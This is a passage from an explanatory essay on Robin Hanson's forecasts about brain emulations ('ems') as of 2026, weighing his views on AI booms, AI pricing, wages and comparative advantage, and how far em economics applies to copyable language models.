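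In the 2026 interview, Hanson said that an emulation was "not obviously" the first kind of AI people would get, but that it wasn't crazy to think it would be the first at human level. He defended the book by arguing that even a future with a 1% chance deserves one book in a hundred. The 1% was a minimum for the book to be worth writing, not his estimate of the odds. He was still presenting the scenario that year, in a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico.

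By then, Hanson's main worry was that ems would arrive later than he had hoped. He thinks rich societies have stopped weeding out harmful cultural changes, and he takes falling birth rates as the clearest sign. If the population shrinks, innovation slows, and groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, may eventually replace the present civilisation. Ems might then have to wait for several rounds of decline and recovery. This argument is unrelated to language models, and such a decline would delay AI research as well as brain research, so it gives no reason to revise a forecast of which comes first.

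Hanson also still expects the present AI boom to end without machines that can do everything. He told Info-Tech Research Group, as he had argued in 2018, that such booms come and go, and said he would bet against this one being the last. When asked whether this time was different, he replied that every time was different in some way. He acknowledged that AI might be much more widely useful than he expected, and recommended insurance that would pay out if many people suddenly lost their jobs to machines.

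Past bursts are weak evidence for a confident bet. If there were three before this one and none was the last, a standard rule of thumb for such short records, from the mathematician Laplace, gives a one in five chance that this one will be. A better estimate would also consider how the cases differ. In earlier booms, programs that did well at one task generally couldn't do others, while current models handle language, programming and mathematics together. Hanson asked for this kind of difference, but it doesn't prove that AI will master the remaining tasks.

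Hanson predicts that spending on software will triple, apparently within about ten years, and that 20% of that larger total will go to AI companies and makers of AI hardware. That would be about half of the AI industry's revenue, so the industry's total revenue would be about 1.2 times what is spent on software today. He expects the effect to be as large as the Internet's or a little larger, which would be just enough to keep the world economy doubling every twenty years. If AI revenue from other kinds of work soon far exceeds AI revenue from software, he will have been wrong about how general the technology is.

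Hanson has therefore kept the scenario but softened his forecast that ems would come before AI. In 2016 he wrote that ems would likely bring the next era, and that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. He now treats emulation as one of several ways that era might begin.

### Workers that can be copied but aren't ems

A commenter on Hanson's post about why the age of em would happen wrote that the exact mechanism probably wouldn't occur, but that its economics were useful for thinking about a world with abundant language models. Much of the argument applies to these models, because companies can copy a trained model as freely as they could copy a trained em.

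The price should also fall towards the cost of running a copy, provided several firms have similar models. Hanson pointed to strong Chinese models that anyone can download, and predicted that AI prices would drop to marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) and that investors in the leading American firms would lose their money. He used the same reasoning to predict that em wages would fall to subsistence. Neither prediction applies to a seller with no close rival.

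The number of AIs would then depend on demand and the law. Hanson told Info-Tech that AIs would multiply explosively if people let the market supply as many as it could support. He thought governments might prevent this, either by restricting AIs out of fear or by growing so fond of them that they protected them from employers. Governments might respond to ems in the same ways, and perhaps be more likely to, because an em could remember having been a person.

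The forecast for human wages applies only partly to current AI. An em can do nearly any job as soon as it can do one, whereas current AI does some tasks very well and others badly. Suppose 1,000 lawyers spend 80% of their time on work that AI learns to do almost for free. Each lawyer can then handle five times as many cases. If lower prices double the demand for legal services, 400 lawyers can do all the work. If demand rises tenfold, there is work for 2,000. Wages could go up or down, but they need not fall to the cost of running a computer until AI can also do the remaining 20%.

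thezvi, in *AI #170*, quotes Hanson in 2026 describing language models as something like an assistant that is always beside him and does what he tells it. For now, in other words, they complement his work. Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects something similar to last. He thinks that many jobs will still require humans even after general AI arrives, because of comparative advantage, and that people will probably have more leisure. Comparative advantage means that people can gain by specialising in what they do least badly, even if a machine does everything better. It gives a reason to expect jobs but doesn't guarantee good pay, because the cost of an equally good machine would still limit the wage.

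Em wages would also be set differently from the price of today's AI systems. Unlike ems, these systems own nothing, receive no pay and don't decide whether to be copied, so the income goes to the companies that run them. The cost of running them sets a minimum price for their work, but no one has to accept a lower standard of living for the price to fall that low. Hanson's account of how selection would favour ems who value even a hard life has no clear counterpart among AI systems, although companies do keep the models that customers prefer and retire the rest.

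Most of the book's social detail doesn't apply to language models either. A model needs no sleep, leisure or virtual home, and it has no childhood memories to share with a clan. It most resembles a spur, because each new conversation typically starts from the same trained state and leaves that state unchanged. But companies replace their models every few months, whereas Hanson thought an em's skills might stay competitive for a subjective century, so an AI company must recover its training costs much faster. If training costs $1 billion and the model does a billion hours of work before a better one replaces it, training adds $1 to the price of each hour, or $2 if the replacement comes twice as soon.

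Hanson's reassurance about human property depends most on what the new workers are like. As with ems, he relies on shared laws and financial markets to protect it, and he conceded that AIs with separate institutions might ask what humans were doing for them. Ems would start out inside human institutions, with human habits and relatives. According to *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson expects other AIs to turn out roughly human too, because people will design them to fill jobs made for humans and the law will constrain them. But a system trained to do a person's job may behave like a person only while doing it. An accurate emulation would have its original's values from the start, while the makers of other AIs have to instil such values and find a way to check that they succeeded.
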